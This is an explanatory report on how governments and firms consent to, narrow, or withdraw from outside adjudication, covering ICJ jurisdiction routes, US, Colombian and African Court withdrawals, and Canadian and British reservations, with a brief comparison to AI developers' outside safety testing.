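# How governments and firms respond to outside bodies that judge their conduct

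## What is external adjudication, and what does consent to it involve?

On 19 November 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, ruled on a sea boundary in the Caribbean and gave Nicaragua waters that Colombia regarded as its own. Colombia had accepted the Court's authority in advance under a 1948 treaty, the Pact of Bogotá. Eight days after the ruling, it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. MercoPress (2012) reported that President Juan Manuel Santos said Colombia's limits should come from agreements and not from the Court's rulings.

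External adjudication is a decision by an outside body on whether a government's or a firm's conduct met a rule or a commitment. A ruling on a maritime boundary also counts, because it settles what each side may do in the disputed waters. Governments and firms often have to consent before an outside body can judge them, and many can later withdraw that consent. This gives the loser of a case choices that an ordinary defendant lacks. A company that invites outsiders to check its claims has similar choices, including an AI developer that lets outside testers examine how safe its systems are.

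### Judgments, findings and hired opinions

Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, describe adjudication as delegating authority to an impartial third party, either a court or an arbitral tribunal. The third party normally decides by rules of law, and its decision binds both sides. In a negotiation between two states, by contrast, nothing is decided unless both agree.

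An ICJ judgment is final, cannot be appealed and legally binds the parties, but the Court has no police or bailiffs to enforce it. If one party does not comply, the other can turn to the UN Security Council, as Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana explain in their *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014). The Court also has no means of enforcing its provisional measures, the binding interim orders it can make before a final judgment to prevent irreparable harm.

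Other outside bodies only make findings or recommendations. A conciliator proposes terms that the parties may decline. The ICJ also gives non-binding advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The United States and the "World Court"* (2018). Opinions that the party under review pays for itself, such as a law firm's view that a plan is lawful or a testing company's report on a product, are even further from adjudication. External review is the broader category that includes adjudication as well as audits and evaluations whose findings are not binding.

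These forms differ both in whether the findings are binding and in who picks the adjudicator, so they are hard to rank from strong to weak. In arbitration, for example, the parties usually help choose the arbitrator, but the decision still binds them.

| Form | Who chooses the decision-maker | Does the finding bind? |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ judgment | The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the judges | Yes |
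| Arbitral award | Usually the parties | Yes |
| Conciliator's report | Usually the parties | No |
| ICJ advisory opinion | The same judges as for judgments | No |
| Audit of a company's accounts | Usually the company, often under a legal duty to have an audit | No |
| Commissioned legal opinion or product evaluation | The client | No, unless a contract makes it so |

### Why an international court needs consent

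Someone sued in a national court cannot refuse to be a defendant, because the court belongs to a state with power over the people and companies within its reach. States have no comparable authority above them. International law requires them to settle disputes peacefully but lets each choose how, so a state that prefers to negotiate has no duty to litigate. Vermeer and Akande treat the need for consent as a consequence of this freedom.

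Every UN member is automatically a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs the Court, but this only makes the state eligible to appear. The Court needs a further act to gain jurisdiction, which is its legal power to hear a case against a particular party. The Security Council cannot confer jurisdiction by recommending that the parties go to court. According to the Court's handbook (International Court of Justice, 2019), the judges in the *Corfu Channel* case did not think such a recommendation was enough to give the Court jurisdiction regardless of the parties' wishes.

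### The four routes to the ICJ

States can give consent in four ways, and the most important difference between them is timing.

Under a special agreement, both governments sign a document sending an existing dispute to the Court. Each side wants a ruling, at least when it signs. Burkina Faso and Niger signed such an agreement over their frontier in February 2009, and the case reached the Court's registry in July 2010.

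A state can also consent after a case is filed against it, which lawyers call *forum prorogatum*. The applicant files against a state that has not consented and invites it to accept the court's jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo did this against France on 9 December 2002, over criminal proceedings in France. France agreed on 11 April 2003, and the International Court of Justice entered the case in its list only then. France also consented when Djibouti sued it. As of the Court's 2019 handbook, no other state had accepted such an invitation. A state can ignore an invitation with little consequence because, since 1978, the Court has kept these applications off its list until the respondent agrees.

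The third route is through treaties. Many treaties on particular subjects, from torture to hostage-taking, contain a clause that lets any party take another to the ICJ over the treaty's meaning or application. States can invoke these clauses decades after making the treaty. Iran sued the United States in 2018 over renewed sanctions, relying on a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. A smaller group of treaties exists only to settle disputes, and these cover almost any legal dispute between members. Vermeer and Akande attribute most of the recent growth in suits based on such treaties to a series of Latin American cases under one of them, the Pact of Bogotá.

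The last route is the optional clause, Article 36(2) of the Statute. A state deposits a declaration with the UN Secretary-General accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance, over legal disputes in general, with any other state that has done the same. Small and middle powers had wanted all parties to the Statute to accept this automatically, but the leading great powers refused, and the clause was the compromise. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counted 74 such declarations among 193 UN members. Most carry reservations, which exclude some disputes or obligations from what the state accepts. Because the declarations are reciprocal, a state that excludes a class of disputes also loses the power to sue others over it.

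States can often withdraw their declarations accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction at any time. Iceland's declaration, deposited in February 2026, accepts jurisdiction only until Iceland gives notice of withdrawal, according to the text in *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

How much does each route matter in practice? Vermeer and Akande sorted the 150 contentious cases that states had brought by December 2019. Eighteen came by special agreement. In another ten the applicant had no earlier consent to rely on and hoped that the respondent would give it after filing; eight of those date from before 1978, when the Court still listed such applications without waiting for the respondent's answer. Eleven were follow-ups to earlier judgments. The remaining 111 rested on consent given in advance,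 by treaty or declaration: applicants invoked the optional clause in 53, a clause in a subject treaty in 59 and a general dispute-settlement treaty in 30, often more than one at once. (The Court's handbook puts special agreements at about a third of its cases, which is hard to square with the seventeen it lists out of 148.)

So in roughly three out of four cases, the respondent had agreed to a category of disputes, perhaps long before and under another government, but not to the case it now faced. Guatemala made a complaint of this sort in 1952, saying it had limited its acceptance to five years because open-ended jurisdiction would bind "future governments and perhaps future generations of Guatemalans".

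### Optional protocols and individual complaints

Some treaties put the court clause in an optional protocol. This is a separate treaty that adds a complaint or court procedure to the main one, and a state can join or leave it independently. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which sets the rules on embassies and diplomats, has a protocol giving the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes about the convention. A government can therefore leave the protocol and keep the convention's protections for its embassies, as the United States announced it would do in 2018. If the court clause is in the main treaty and states have no right to opt out of it, a government has to leave the whole treaty to escape the court's jurisdiction.

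Only states can appear as parties before the ICJ. Private people write to the Court almost daily, according to its handbook, and get a standard reply. The Court can hear their grievance only if their own government takes it up as a dispute between states.

Individual complaint procedures fill part of that gap. The European Court of Human Rights hears applications from people against European governments, and states that join the European Convention on Human Rights must now accept this. Elsewhere, governments often choose separately whether to allow individual complaints. The first Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, lets people who have exhausted the remedies at home complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose conclusions are not binding in the way a judgment is. A state party to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights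 must make an extra declaration before individuals can sue it there directly. These procedures expose governments to a different risk from the ICJ, because a prisoner or a dispossessed farmer usually has none of the diplomatic reasons that other states have for not suing.

### Jurisdiction is fixed on the day of filing

A government might hope to escape a case if its consent ends partway through. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on 17 December 1951 over its treatment of a Liechtenstein national named Friedrich Nottebohm. Guatemala's five-year declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction expired on 26 January 1952, and Guatemala argued that the Court's power over it had expired too. It also argued that the judges could not rule on that question, because their authority to settle disputes about jurisdiction covered only whether a claim fell within the categories in Article 36(2).

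In the *Nottebohm Case* (1953), the International Court of Justice unanimously rejected Guatemala's objection. It held that an international tribunal can decide on its own jurisdiction unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It also separated two things that Guatemala had confused: "the seising of the Court is one thing, the administration of justice is another". The declarations determine whether a state can bring a case. Once a state has validly done so, the Statute and the Court's rules apply, and the judges must deal with the claim in all its aspects, even if a declaration later expires or is withdrawn. An application filed after Guatemala's declaration expired would have failed.

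Colombia faced the same rule, with a complication. Under the Pact of Bogotá, a withdrawal takes effect one year after a state gives notice. Nicaragua sued again on 26 November 2013, a day before the year was up, alleging that Colombia was violating the rights Nicaragua had won in 2012. Colombia pointed to a sentence in the Pact under which a withdrawal does not affect proceedings begun before the notice. It argued that this implied the treaty stopped covering new proceedings as soon as notice was given.

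The International Court of Justice disagreed in *Alleged Violations of Sovereign Rights and Maritime Spaces in the Caribbean Sea* (2016). Members of the Pact accept jurisdiction for as long as the treaty is in force between them. Jurisdiction therefore ends when the treaty stops applying to a departing member, a year after the letter announcing its withdrawal. On Colombia's reading, most of the Pact's articles would have lost their effect while the Pact was still in force.

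A notice period thus gives opponents a last chance to sue, but it lasts only as long as the state agreed to. Penny points out that some states keep the right to change or end their optional-clause declarations with immediate effect, so an opponent that has not already filed gets no last chance.

### How firms differ

A firm cannot end the jurisdiction of its own country's courts by giving notice. It can appeal, lobby for a change in the law or move its business, but while it stays within a court's reach, the court's jurisdiction does not depend on its agreement.

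Much of the judging of firms happens outside courts, though, where firms consent by contract much as states consent by treaty. Two companies may agree to send disputes to arbitration, and commonly each names one arbitrator, with the third chosen jointly or by an institution. Agreeing to arbitrate is voluntary, but courts in most countries will enforce the award. Auditors are in a weaker position than arbitrators. The law may require a company to have an audit, but the company generally selects the auditor, pays the fee and can later appoint another. Choosing or changing reviewers to get a more favourable opinion is called opinion shopping.

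Voluntary evaluations leave the firm with the most control, because it decides whether to have one, who does it, what the evaluators may see and often what they may publish. An evaluator whose access ends halfway through the work has no protection like the *Nottebohm* rule unless the contract provides it. A firm that lets an agreement lapse also need not notify anyone or give reasons, so its exit can be much harder to spot than Colombia's.

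### The range of responses

A party that faces an unwelcome case or ruling has roughly seven options, ordered here by how much of the outside body's authority each one rejects, from least to most.

1. Full compliance: Libya withdrew from the Aouzou Strip in 1994, within months of an ICJ judgment for Chad.
2. Partial compliance: after losing in the European Court of Human Rights in 2005 over its ban on prisoners voting, Britain eventually let some prisoners on temporary release vote and kept the ban for convicted prisoners in custody.
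3. Outright non-compliance, in which a party stays under the body's jurisdiction and does not do what the ruling requires: the ICJ faulted Colombia in 2022 for harassing Nicaraguan fishing vessels and failing to respect the earlier judgment, Courthouse News reported.
4. Non-appearance, or refusing to take part in proceedings: Guatemala sent nobody to the *Nottebohm* hearing in 1953.
5. New reservations: in August 2023, two months after Iran sued it, Canada made six months' written warning a condition of future suits under the optional clause.
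6. Withdrawal: the United States ended its optional-clause acceptance in 1985, after the ICJ took up a case brought by Nicaragua.
7. An attack on the body itself, or backlash, which aims to reduce or end a court's authority over everyone: southern African leaders suspended their regional tribunal in 2010, after it had ruled against Zimbabwe over the seizure of farms.

Parties combine these responses and sometimes reverse course. Colombia left the Pact of Bogotá but still sent a large legal team to The Hague in 2015 to contest Nicaragua's new case. Guatemala stayed away from the hearing on jurisdiction, then returned to argue the merits and won in 1955.

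## What happens when a government withdraws after losing a case?

Withdrawal nearly always comes too late to affect the case that provoked it. Under the *Nottebohm* rule, a case validly filed before a withdrawal survives it, and many governments have to give notice before they leave. A government that withdraws is protected from later suits, but at the ICJ it also gives up its own right to sue.

### Nicaragua v. United States

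In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA helped to mine Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua could challenge these actions at the ICJ because both countries had accepted the optional clause. The United States had done so in August 1946, on terms that required six months' notice to end its acceptance.

On 6 April 1984 George Shultz, the US secretary of state, tried to exclude the dispute without waiting six months. He notified the UN Secretary-General that the United States would not accept suits over events in Central America for two years, starting immediately. Nicaragua filed its case three days later.

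The American lawyers made two main arguments for why the exclusion was effective. The first was that the six-month notice period applied to ending the declaration, and the exclusion only changed it. The second was that Nicaragua could end its own declaration without notice, so reciprocity should give the United States the same freedom.

In its ruling on jurisdiction that November, the ICJ (1984) rejected both arguments. It held that the six months' notice the United States had promised applied to this kind of change too. Reciprocity concerns what each side has agreed to submit to the Court, so the United States could not use it to escape a formal condition of its own declaration. Nicaragua could not have withdrawn immediately either, because good faith requires reasonable notice even when a declaration has no time limit, and three days was not reasonable. The Court also found that a 1956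 treaty of friendship between the two countries gave it jurisdiction over part of the claim, so even a valid exclusion would not have ended the whole case.

The United States announced on 18 January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case. On 7 October, Shultz gave notice ending the 1946 declaration altogether, according to *The ICJ and Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Scott and Carr, 1987). This time the United States observed the six-month notice period, which ended in April 1986. The Court continued without the United States and gave judgment on 27 June 1986. It held that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, intervened in its affairs and interrupted its maritime trade, and that it owed compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance and never paid. Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991, after a change of government.

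The United States avoided payment by refusing to pay and by using its Security Council veto. It could have done both without withdrawing its declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, so it is hard to credit the withdrawal with that result. Staying away from the proceedings probably hurt its defence, since the judges had to decide disputed facts about a covert war without American lawyers to contest the evidence. After the withdrawal, the United States could no longer sue or be sued under the optional clause. But it was still bound by many treaties with their own ICJ clauses, and the next run of cases came under one of those.

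### LaGrand, Avena and Medellín

Article 36 of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police to tell arrested foreigners, without delay, of their right to contact their consulate. An optional protocol lets parties sue each other over breaches at the International Court of Justice. The United States was an early supporter of this kind of compulsory settlement and joined both treaties in 1969. *The United States' Withdrawal from International Court of Justice Jurisdiction* (Quigley, 2009) traces what followed.

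Three countries sued over nationals on American death rows whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate, which Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations guarantees. Paraguay sued first, in 1998. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered the United States to stop the execution of Angel Breard, but Virginia executed him anyway, and Paraguay later dropped the case. Germany sued in 1999 over two brothers named LaGrand. Arizona had already executed one, and it executed the other despite a similar order. Germany continued its case and in 2001 won on every important point. The ICJ held that Article 36 gives rights to the prisoner as well as to the prisoner's home country, that the United States must review convictions obtained in breach of it, and that the Court's provisional measures are binding, which no earlier judgment had settled.

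Mexico's case, *Avena*, was much bigger, initially covering 54 prisoners in nine states and later 52. In March 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had failed to inform 51 of them of their rights. The United States had proposed to leave any review to the clemency process, in which a governor or board can spare a prisoner, but the judges wanted courts to carry it out.

President George W. Bush's administration disagreed with the ruling but decided to obey it. In February 2005 Bush issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the judgment. On 7 March the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, notified the UN that the United States was leaving the optional protocol. When reporters asked how the two decisions fitted together, a State Department spokesman, Adam Ereli, said the country would honour a judgment it had agreed to accept but would settle future consular disputes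 some other way. Another official said the aim was "protecting against future International Court of Justice judgments" of the same kind.

Complying with the old judgment and then leaving is about as respectful as an exit can be, but Bush could not make the country comply. José Medellín, one of the 51, asked the US Supreme Court to enforce *Avena* against Texas. In *Medellín v. Texas*, in March 2008, the justices held by six to three that American courts could not enforce the ICJ's judgment without legislation from Congress, and that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas obey it. Mexico returned to the ICJ that June. It could do so despite the US withdrawal because a party to a decided case can still ask the ICJ to interpret its judgment. The ICJ ordered the United States to prevent the execution while it considered the request, but Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008. The following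 January, the ICJ declined to interpret *Avena* but found that the United States had breached the order.

The withdrawal did not release the United States from *Avena*, which failed for reasons of American constitutional law. It did shield the United States from suits over other foreign prisoners. In 2006 the Supreme Court also cited the withdrawal as one more reason to give little weight to the ICJ's reading of Article 36, an effect Rice may not have intended. Quigley thinks the Court was mistaken, since the United States was still a party to the ICJ's Statute and had been a party to the consular cases.

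By withdrawing, the United States gave up its own right to sue. Quigley gives a small example. American diplomats in London were refusing to pay the city's congestion charge, which they regarded as a tax. After withdrawing, the United States probably had no way to take Britain to the ICJ over whether consuls were exempt. Losing the right to sue would matter more if American consulates were attacked.

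### Was the 2005 withdrawal valid?

The optional protocol has no withdrawal clause. Such treaties usually fall under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a convention the United States has not joined but largely treats as customary law. Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

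Quigley argues that the United States would struggle to meet this test. The state that wants to leave bears the burden of proof, and nobody at the drafting conference mentioned withdrawal. The American delegation had regarded compulsory settlement as central to the consular convention. Rice's letter also contained no notice period.

Anthony Aust, a treaty-law specialist whom Quigley quotes and tries to rebut, reasoned that courts have jurisdiction over states only by consent, so a state should be able to leave a treaty that only confers jurisdiction. He added that states had left such protocols without legal objection. Quigley's answer to this second point is strong, because Aust cited only the American withdrawal and Quigley searched for others and found none. Quigley is less persuasive on consent. He objects that every treaty rests on consent, so Aust's reasoning would let states leave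 any of them. But a promise to behave in a certain way is plausibly different from a promise to let judges decide whether one has, and governments regularly end optional-clause declarations without anyone calling it unlawful.

The lack of notice is harder to defend. Even if the United States was free to withdraw, Article 56 would have kept it bound until March 2006. No state sued to test whether it was still bound.

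### The two American withdrawals of 2018

On 3 October 2018 the ICJ ordered the United States to stop its renewed sanctions from blocking Iran's imports of medicine, food and parts needed for civil aircraft safety. The same day, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States was ending its 1955 treaty of friendship with Iran, under which Iran had sued. John Bolton, the national security adviser, then announced that the United States was also withdrawing from the optional protocol on diplomatic relations. Palestine had used that protocol five days earlier to sue the United States over moving its embassy to Jerusalem.

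Both cases had been filed before the withdrawals, so neither withdrawal could end them. The 1955 treaty also required a year's notice. In February 2021 the Court confirmed that it had jurisdiction over Iran's sanctions claim. The diplomatic protocol, like the consular one, has no withdrawal clause, so Quigley's objection applies to it too.

A government that withdraws from a treaty can lose a means of suing other governments. When Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in 1979, the United States quickly sued Iran and won a ruling that helped it rally opinion abroad. Scott and Carr list the treaties it relied on: the consular protocol, the diplomatic protocol and the 1955 treaty. By the end of 2018 the United States had withdrawn from all three.

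### Colombia and the Pact of Bogotá

Colombia first tried to avoid the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice on 5 December 2001, when it ended its optional-clause declaration the day before Nicaragua first sued it over their Caribbean boundary. The attempt failed because the Pact of Bogotá gave the Court jurisdiction by itself. After losing in November 2012, Colombia left the Pact too, but it had to give a year's notice, and Nicaragua filed two more cases in that time.

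In the earlier case, filed in September 2013, Nicaragua asked the Court to divide the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from Nicaragua's coast. Colombia won that case in July 2023, when the Court held that Nicaragua's claim could not extend within 200 nautical miles of Colombia's coast. Colombia had lost the November case, about violations of the 2012 judgment, in 2022.

Colombia's withdrawal from the Pact left the 2012 boundary in place and probably led Nicaragua to file at least one of its later suits sooner, because it created a deadline. But since the withdrawal took effect, no member of the Pact has been able to use the treaty to sue Colombia. Colombia can't use it to sue them either, though this loss has been mostly theoretical because Colombia has seldom gone to the Court as a claimant.

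### The African Court

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights sits in Arusha, Tanzania. A state can let individuals and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) sue it there directly by making an extra declaration under Article 34(6) of the Court's founding protocol. Twelve of the African Union's 55 members have made this declaration, and five of the twelve have withdrawn it.

In *International courts and sovereignty politics*, Ravn, Plagis and Madsen compared the official reasons for the first four withdrawals with the cases then before the African Court. Tunisia, which withdrew later, notified the African Union on 7 March 2025, according to the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria (2025). It gave no official reason, according to International IDEA's *Tunisia withdraws individuals' and NGOs' access to African Court* (2025).

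| State | Notice | In effect | Case most closely linked to the exit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 24 February 2016 | 1 March 2017 | *Ingabire*, brought by a jailed opposition leader; hearing due nine days later | Convicted genocide fugitives were using the Court as a platform |
| Tanzania | 14 November 2019 | 22 November 2020 | *Rajabu*, on mandatory death sentences | The Court disregarded Tanzania's condition that applicants first exhaust remedies at home |
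| Benin | 24 March 2020 | March 2021 | *Kodeih*, a property dispute, and *Ajavon*, brought by an opposition politician | The Court interfered in matters outside its powers and created legal uncertainty that harmed the economy |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 28 April 2020 | April 2021 | *Soro*; six days earlier the Court had suspended arrest warrants against a would-be presidential candidate | The Court undermined sovereignty and the national courts |
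| Tunisia | 7 March 2025 | March 2026 | Possibly *Belguith*, a 2022 ruling against the president's emergency decrees | None |

The link between losing a case and withdrawing is clearest for Côte d'Ivoire, where the timing is hard to explain any other way. Some observers say *Rajabu* finally prompted Tanzania to withdraw, but the Court decided it two weeks after Tanzania gave notice, so at most the government was anticipating a defeat. Tanzania also had a more general grievance, having faced nearly half of all the applications the Court had ever received, many from prisoners challenging their trials. Benin's official complaint was about *Kodeih*, but four months before leaving it had also lost the damages phase of *Ajavon*, at a cost of 114 billion CFA francs (about €174 million).

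Rwanda asked the African Court to suspend the cases against it while it reviewed its declaration, and did not attend the hearing. In *Ingabire Victoire Umuhoza v. Republic of Rwanda*, decided on 3 June 2016, the Court unanimously held that Rwanda could withdraw. The judges reasoned that the declaration was optional and unilateral, so the law of treaties did not govern it and a sovereign state could take it back. But they also reasoned that a declaration gives rights to individuals, who need time and legal certainty, so they voted nine to two to require a year's notice. They took that period from the American Convention on Human Rights and Article 56 of the Vienna Convention. The Court also held unanimously that Ingabire's case would continue, and its later rulings extended the same protection to new cases filed during the notice year.

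Applicants kept filing cases against Benin in the year between its notice and its withdrawal taking effect. The politician behind *Ajavon* filed two more, and another regular litigant filed four. In April 2020, less than a month after Benin gave notice, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered it to suspend its local elections, but Benin held them anyway.

*Decisions of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights during 2020* (Makunya, 2021) reports that Benin, Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire continued to argue their remaining cases. But Rwanda told the Court to stop sending it documents. The judges issued five default judgments in Rwanda's absence in 2020, but found no violation in one of them.

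Over a longer period, the withdrawals did what the governments wanted. By Makunya's count, cases against the first four states to withdraw made up 76.8% of all the cases the Court had received. New filings fell from 66 in 2019 to eight in 2025, according to The Citizen's *All eyes on Samia as African Court opens judicial year in Arusha* (2026). People in the states that withdrew can still complain to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which makes recommendations and can refer cases to the Court. Makunya found that the Commission had referred only three cases in the Court's history.

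These governments gave up very little themselves. A state that leaves the optional clause can no longer use it to sue others, but the Article 34(6) declaration never gave governments a right to sue anyone, so the loss fell on their citizens. That may be one reason none of the five had returned by July 2026, when La Nouvelle Tribune's *Amnesty International appelle à un sursaut politique en faveur de la Cour* (2026) reported seven declarations still in force. Tanzania may be the first to return. The Citizen's *Tanzania now moves to rejoin continental court* (2026) reports that a deputy minister confirmed the government had begun discussing how to rejoin.

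### Did other states follow the United States?

The American exit from the optional clause in 1985 set off what Scott and Carr called "a small storm of controversy and concern", partly about the Court's future. There were some grounds for one prediction, that many other states would leave too. France had ended its declaration in January 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. Israel left in November 1985, within weeks of the American notice. Scott and Carr could list only three recent acceptances, by Costa Rica, Togo and Barbados.

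The exodus did not happen. In the mid-1980s fewer than 50 states had declarations in force, out of 159 UN members. Penny's 2026 count was 74 out of 193, so the share has risen from under a third to 38%. (The number of declarations says nothing about how much each one covers.)

The record of the great powers does not support the prediction, even though Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still has a declaration. Russia never made one, and France and China no longer had theirs by 1974, so none of them was following the United States.

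The African Court has come closer to the wave of withdrawals that people feared at the International Court of Justice in 1985. Five of the twelve states that have made declarations letting individuals and NGOs sue them before the African Court have withdrawn them. Côte d'Ivoire's notice came five weeks after Benin's and echoed its wording. But Niger and Guinea-Bissau made new declarations in late 2021. The difference in what governments give up by withdrawing probably matters. A small state that withdraws from the International Court's optional clause loses a way to sue bigger states, and in 1985 Nicaragua had just shown that such a suit could work.

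## How can a government narrow a court's jurisdiction without leaving?

A government that fears a lawsuit at the ICJ can keep its optional-clause declaration but add reservations excluding the disputes it least wants to litigate. It still counts as a state that accepts the Court's jurisdiction, much as some AI developers have signed only part of a voluntary code. Penny found at least one substantive reservation in 58 of the 74 declarations in force when he wrote. Iceland has since brought the number of declarations to 75 (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). The one limit in its declaration concerns disputes over the law of the sea.

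Article 36(3) of the Statute lets states make their acceptance conditional on reciprocity or limit it to a certain time. It mentions no other conditions, but governments began adding others almost at once. The League of Nations, which preceded the UN, supported this because it wanted more states to accept some jurisdiction. The judges can hear a dispute under the clause only if both states' declarations cover it.

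### Types of reservation

Many reservations exclude a particular subject. Germany excludes suits over sending its armed forces abroad or the military use of its territory. Marquardt (2026) notes in *Necessitated Negotiations* that this shields Germany from suits over American operations at the Ramstein air base. Britain excludes disputes over nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty join the case. Japan excluded disputes over the living resources of the sea in 2015, the year after it lost a case about whaling.

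Other reservations set a cut-off date. Britain accepts only disputes that arose after 1 January 1987 and concern events after that date. Latvia chose the day it deposited its declaration, 24 September 2019, according to the ICJ's *Latvia, Republic of* (2019). A government can also move an existing date forward, which removes decades of its past conduct from the court's jurisdiction.

A state may refuse suits from a whole group of states. Britain and its dominions began excluding suits from each other in the late 1920s, when they all owed allegiance to one monarch and did not regard their disputes as truly international. That reason no longer applies, but the Commonwealth reservation alone still stops 55 UN members from suing Canada under the clause. In 1974, two years after Pakistan left the Commonwealth, India widened its reservation to cover former members. Pakistan sued in 1999 over the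 destruction of one of its aircraft and called the reservation discriminatory, but the Court applied it. Britain made the same change in the mid-2000s, after learning that Mauritius might leave the Commonwealth to sue over the Chagos Islands. Barelli (2023), in *A Heartfelt Commitment to the International Rule of Law?*, calls this a deliberate attempt to keep Mauritius out of court.

Self-judging reservations are the most controversial, because the state itself decides whether they apply. The Philippines excludes any dispute that it "considers to be essentially within its domestic jurisdiction", and four other states have similar terms. Canada's wording is similar, but it excludes questions that fall within its jurisdiction "by international law", so the judges can check whether the reservation applies.

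Finally, a government can add an "anti-ambush" clause to its declaration, refusing suits from any state that accepts the Court's jurisdiction only for the dispute in question, or that accepted it less than twelve months before filing. Governments adopted these clauses in response to a case between Portugal and India. Portugal accepted the Court's jurisdiction in December 1955 and sued India three days later. The Court held in 1957 that a state with a declaration must expect to be sued by another state as early as the day that state joins.

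### Canada and the Spanish trawler

Canada has had a declaration since 1930, and has twice used reservations to protect a policy whose legality was in doubt. In April 1970, as it prepared to control pollution in the Arctic and manage fishing off its coasts, it excluded disputes over both. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the House of Commons that Canada would not litigate "vital issues where the law is either inadequate or non-existent". He hoped that new rules would soon make the reservation unnecessary. Canada dropped the reservation in 1985, but on the same day moved its cut-off date from 1970 to 1985, which arguably protected the same measures.

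On 10 May 1994 Canada's government introduced a bill allowing its officers to act against certain foreign fishing vessels in the north-west Atlantic, beyond the country's 200-mile zone. The same day, it excluded disputes about such measures from its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. The law came into force two days later. In March 1995 Canadian officers boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into a Canadian port, and Spain sued.

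In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* judgment of December 1998, the Court held that it had no jurisdiction because the reservation covered the seizure, whether or not the seizure was lawful. The judges observed that states sometimes make reservations "precisely because they feel vulnerable about the legality of their position or policy". The Court read the text in a natural and reasonable way, with regard to what Canada had meant by it, and saw no reason to interpret it narrowly.

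Several judges were unhappy with the ruling. Pieter Kooijmans voted with the majority "with a heavy heart". Mohammed Bedjaoui, dissenting, objected that a state cannot submit to justice only for the acts it believes lawful. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's president, replied in effect that a reservation covering only lawful conduct would have little point. Schwebel's argument is hard to answer as long as jurisdiction depends on consent. The two sides did settle the fishing dispute, and the episode helped bring about stricter international rules on shared fish stocks. But no court ever decided whether Canada was entitled to seize the ship. Canada had described the 1994 reservation as temporary, but it is still in force.

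### Iran's lawsuit and the 2023 declaration

On 26 June 2023 Iran deposited its first declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in over seventy years, limited to disputes about the immunity of states and their property. The next day it sued Canada over Canada's treatment of Iranian state immunity, because Canadian law lets victims of terrorism sue certain foreign states. Iran could sue so soon because Canada had no anti-ambush clause, which would have excluded cases brought by states that had only just accepted the court's jurisdiction.

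Canada replaced its declaration on 28 August. The ICJ's *Canada* (2023) reproduces the new text, which keeps the old reservations and adds two. One is an anti-ambush clause. The other excludes any claim unless, at least six months before filing, the claimant gave Canada written notice of the dispute and of its intention to go to the Court if they could not settle it. Canada also kept its right to change its reservations by notifying the UN Secretary-General, "with effect as from the moment of such notification".

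Each of these terms has precedents, but together they let Canada see a case coming and then block it. Suppose that a state with a long-standing declaration wants to sue Canada in 2027:

| Date | What the claimant can do | What Canada can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Send written notice of the dispute and its intention to sue | Begin talks, or exclude the dispute that same day |
| 2 March to 31 August | Negotiate; an application filed now would fail for lack of notice | Exclude the dispute, or end the declaration, with immediate effect |
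| 1 September | File, if Canada has not excluded the dispute | Contest the case, if the claimant has filed |
| After filing | Continue the case | Change its declaration for future cases only |

Before 2023, Canada could already exclude disputes from the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction with immediate effect, but it had to know a case was coming, and Iran sued without warning. Canada now requires every claimant to give notice before suing. Once notified, the Canadian cabinet can exclude the dispute without asking Parliament.

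The new declaration does not affect Iran's case, because Iran filed first. Penny thinks the Court will probably find that it has jurisdiction. The notice clause matters for states that joined the system long ago. Canada did not need it to prevent a repeat of Iran's case, because the anti-ambush clause would have made Iran wait a year and might have barred such a narrow declaration altogether. Penny mentions climate litigation as a foreseeable risk, since the UN General Assembly had asked the Court for an opinion on climate obligations five months before the new declaration, but there is no evidence that this was Canada's motive.

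### Britain's clause and its imitators

Canada copied the notice clause almost word for word from Britain, which had devised it after being sued by the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons. The Marshall Islands accepted the Court's jurisdiction on 24 April 2013, and exactly a year later sued Britain and other nuclear powers for failing to pursue disarmament. Britain already excluded suits by states that had accepted jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier, but by then that exclusion no longer applied to the Marshall Islands.

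Britain told the Court that it had not known of any dispute and should have had notice of the claim. In October 2016 the judges rejected a general duty to give notice. But they split eight to eight on whether a dispute existed, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Britain, on the ground that Britain could not have known that the Marshall Islands opposed its position. Although it had won, Britain amended its own declaration in February 2017 to require the notice that the Court had refused to require.

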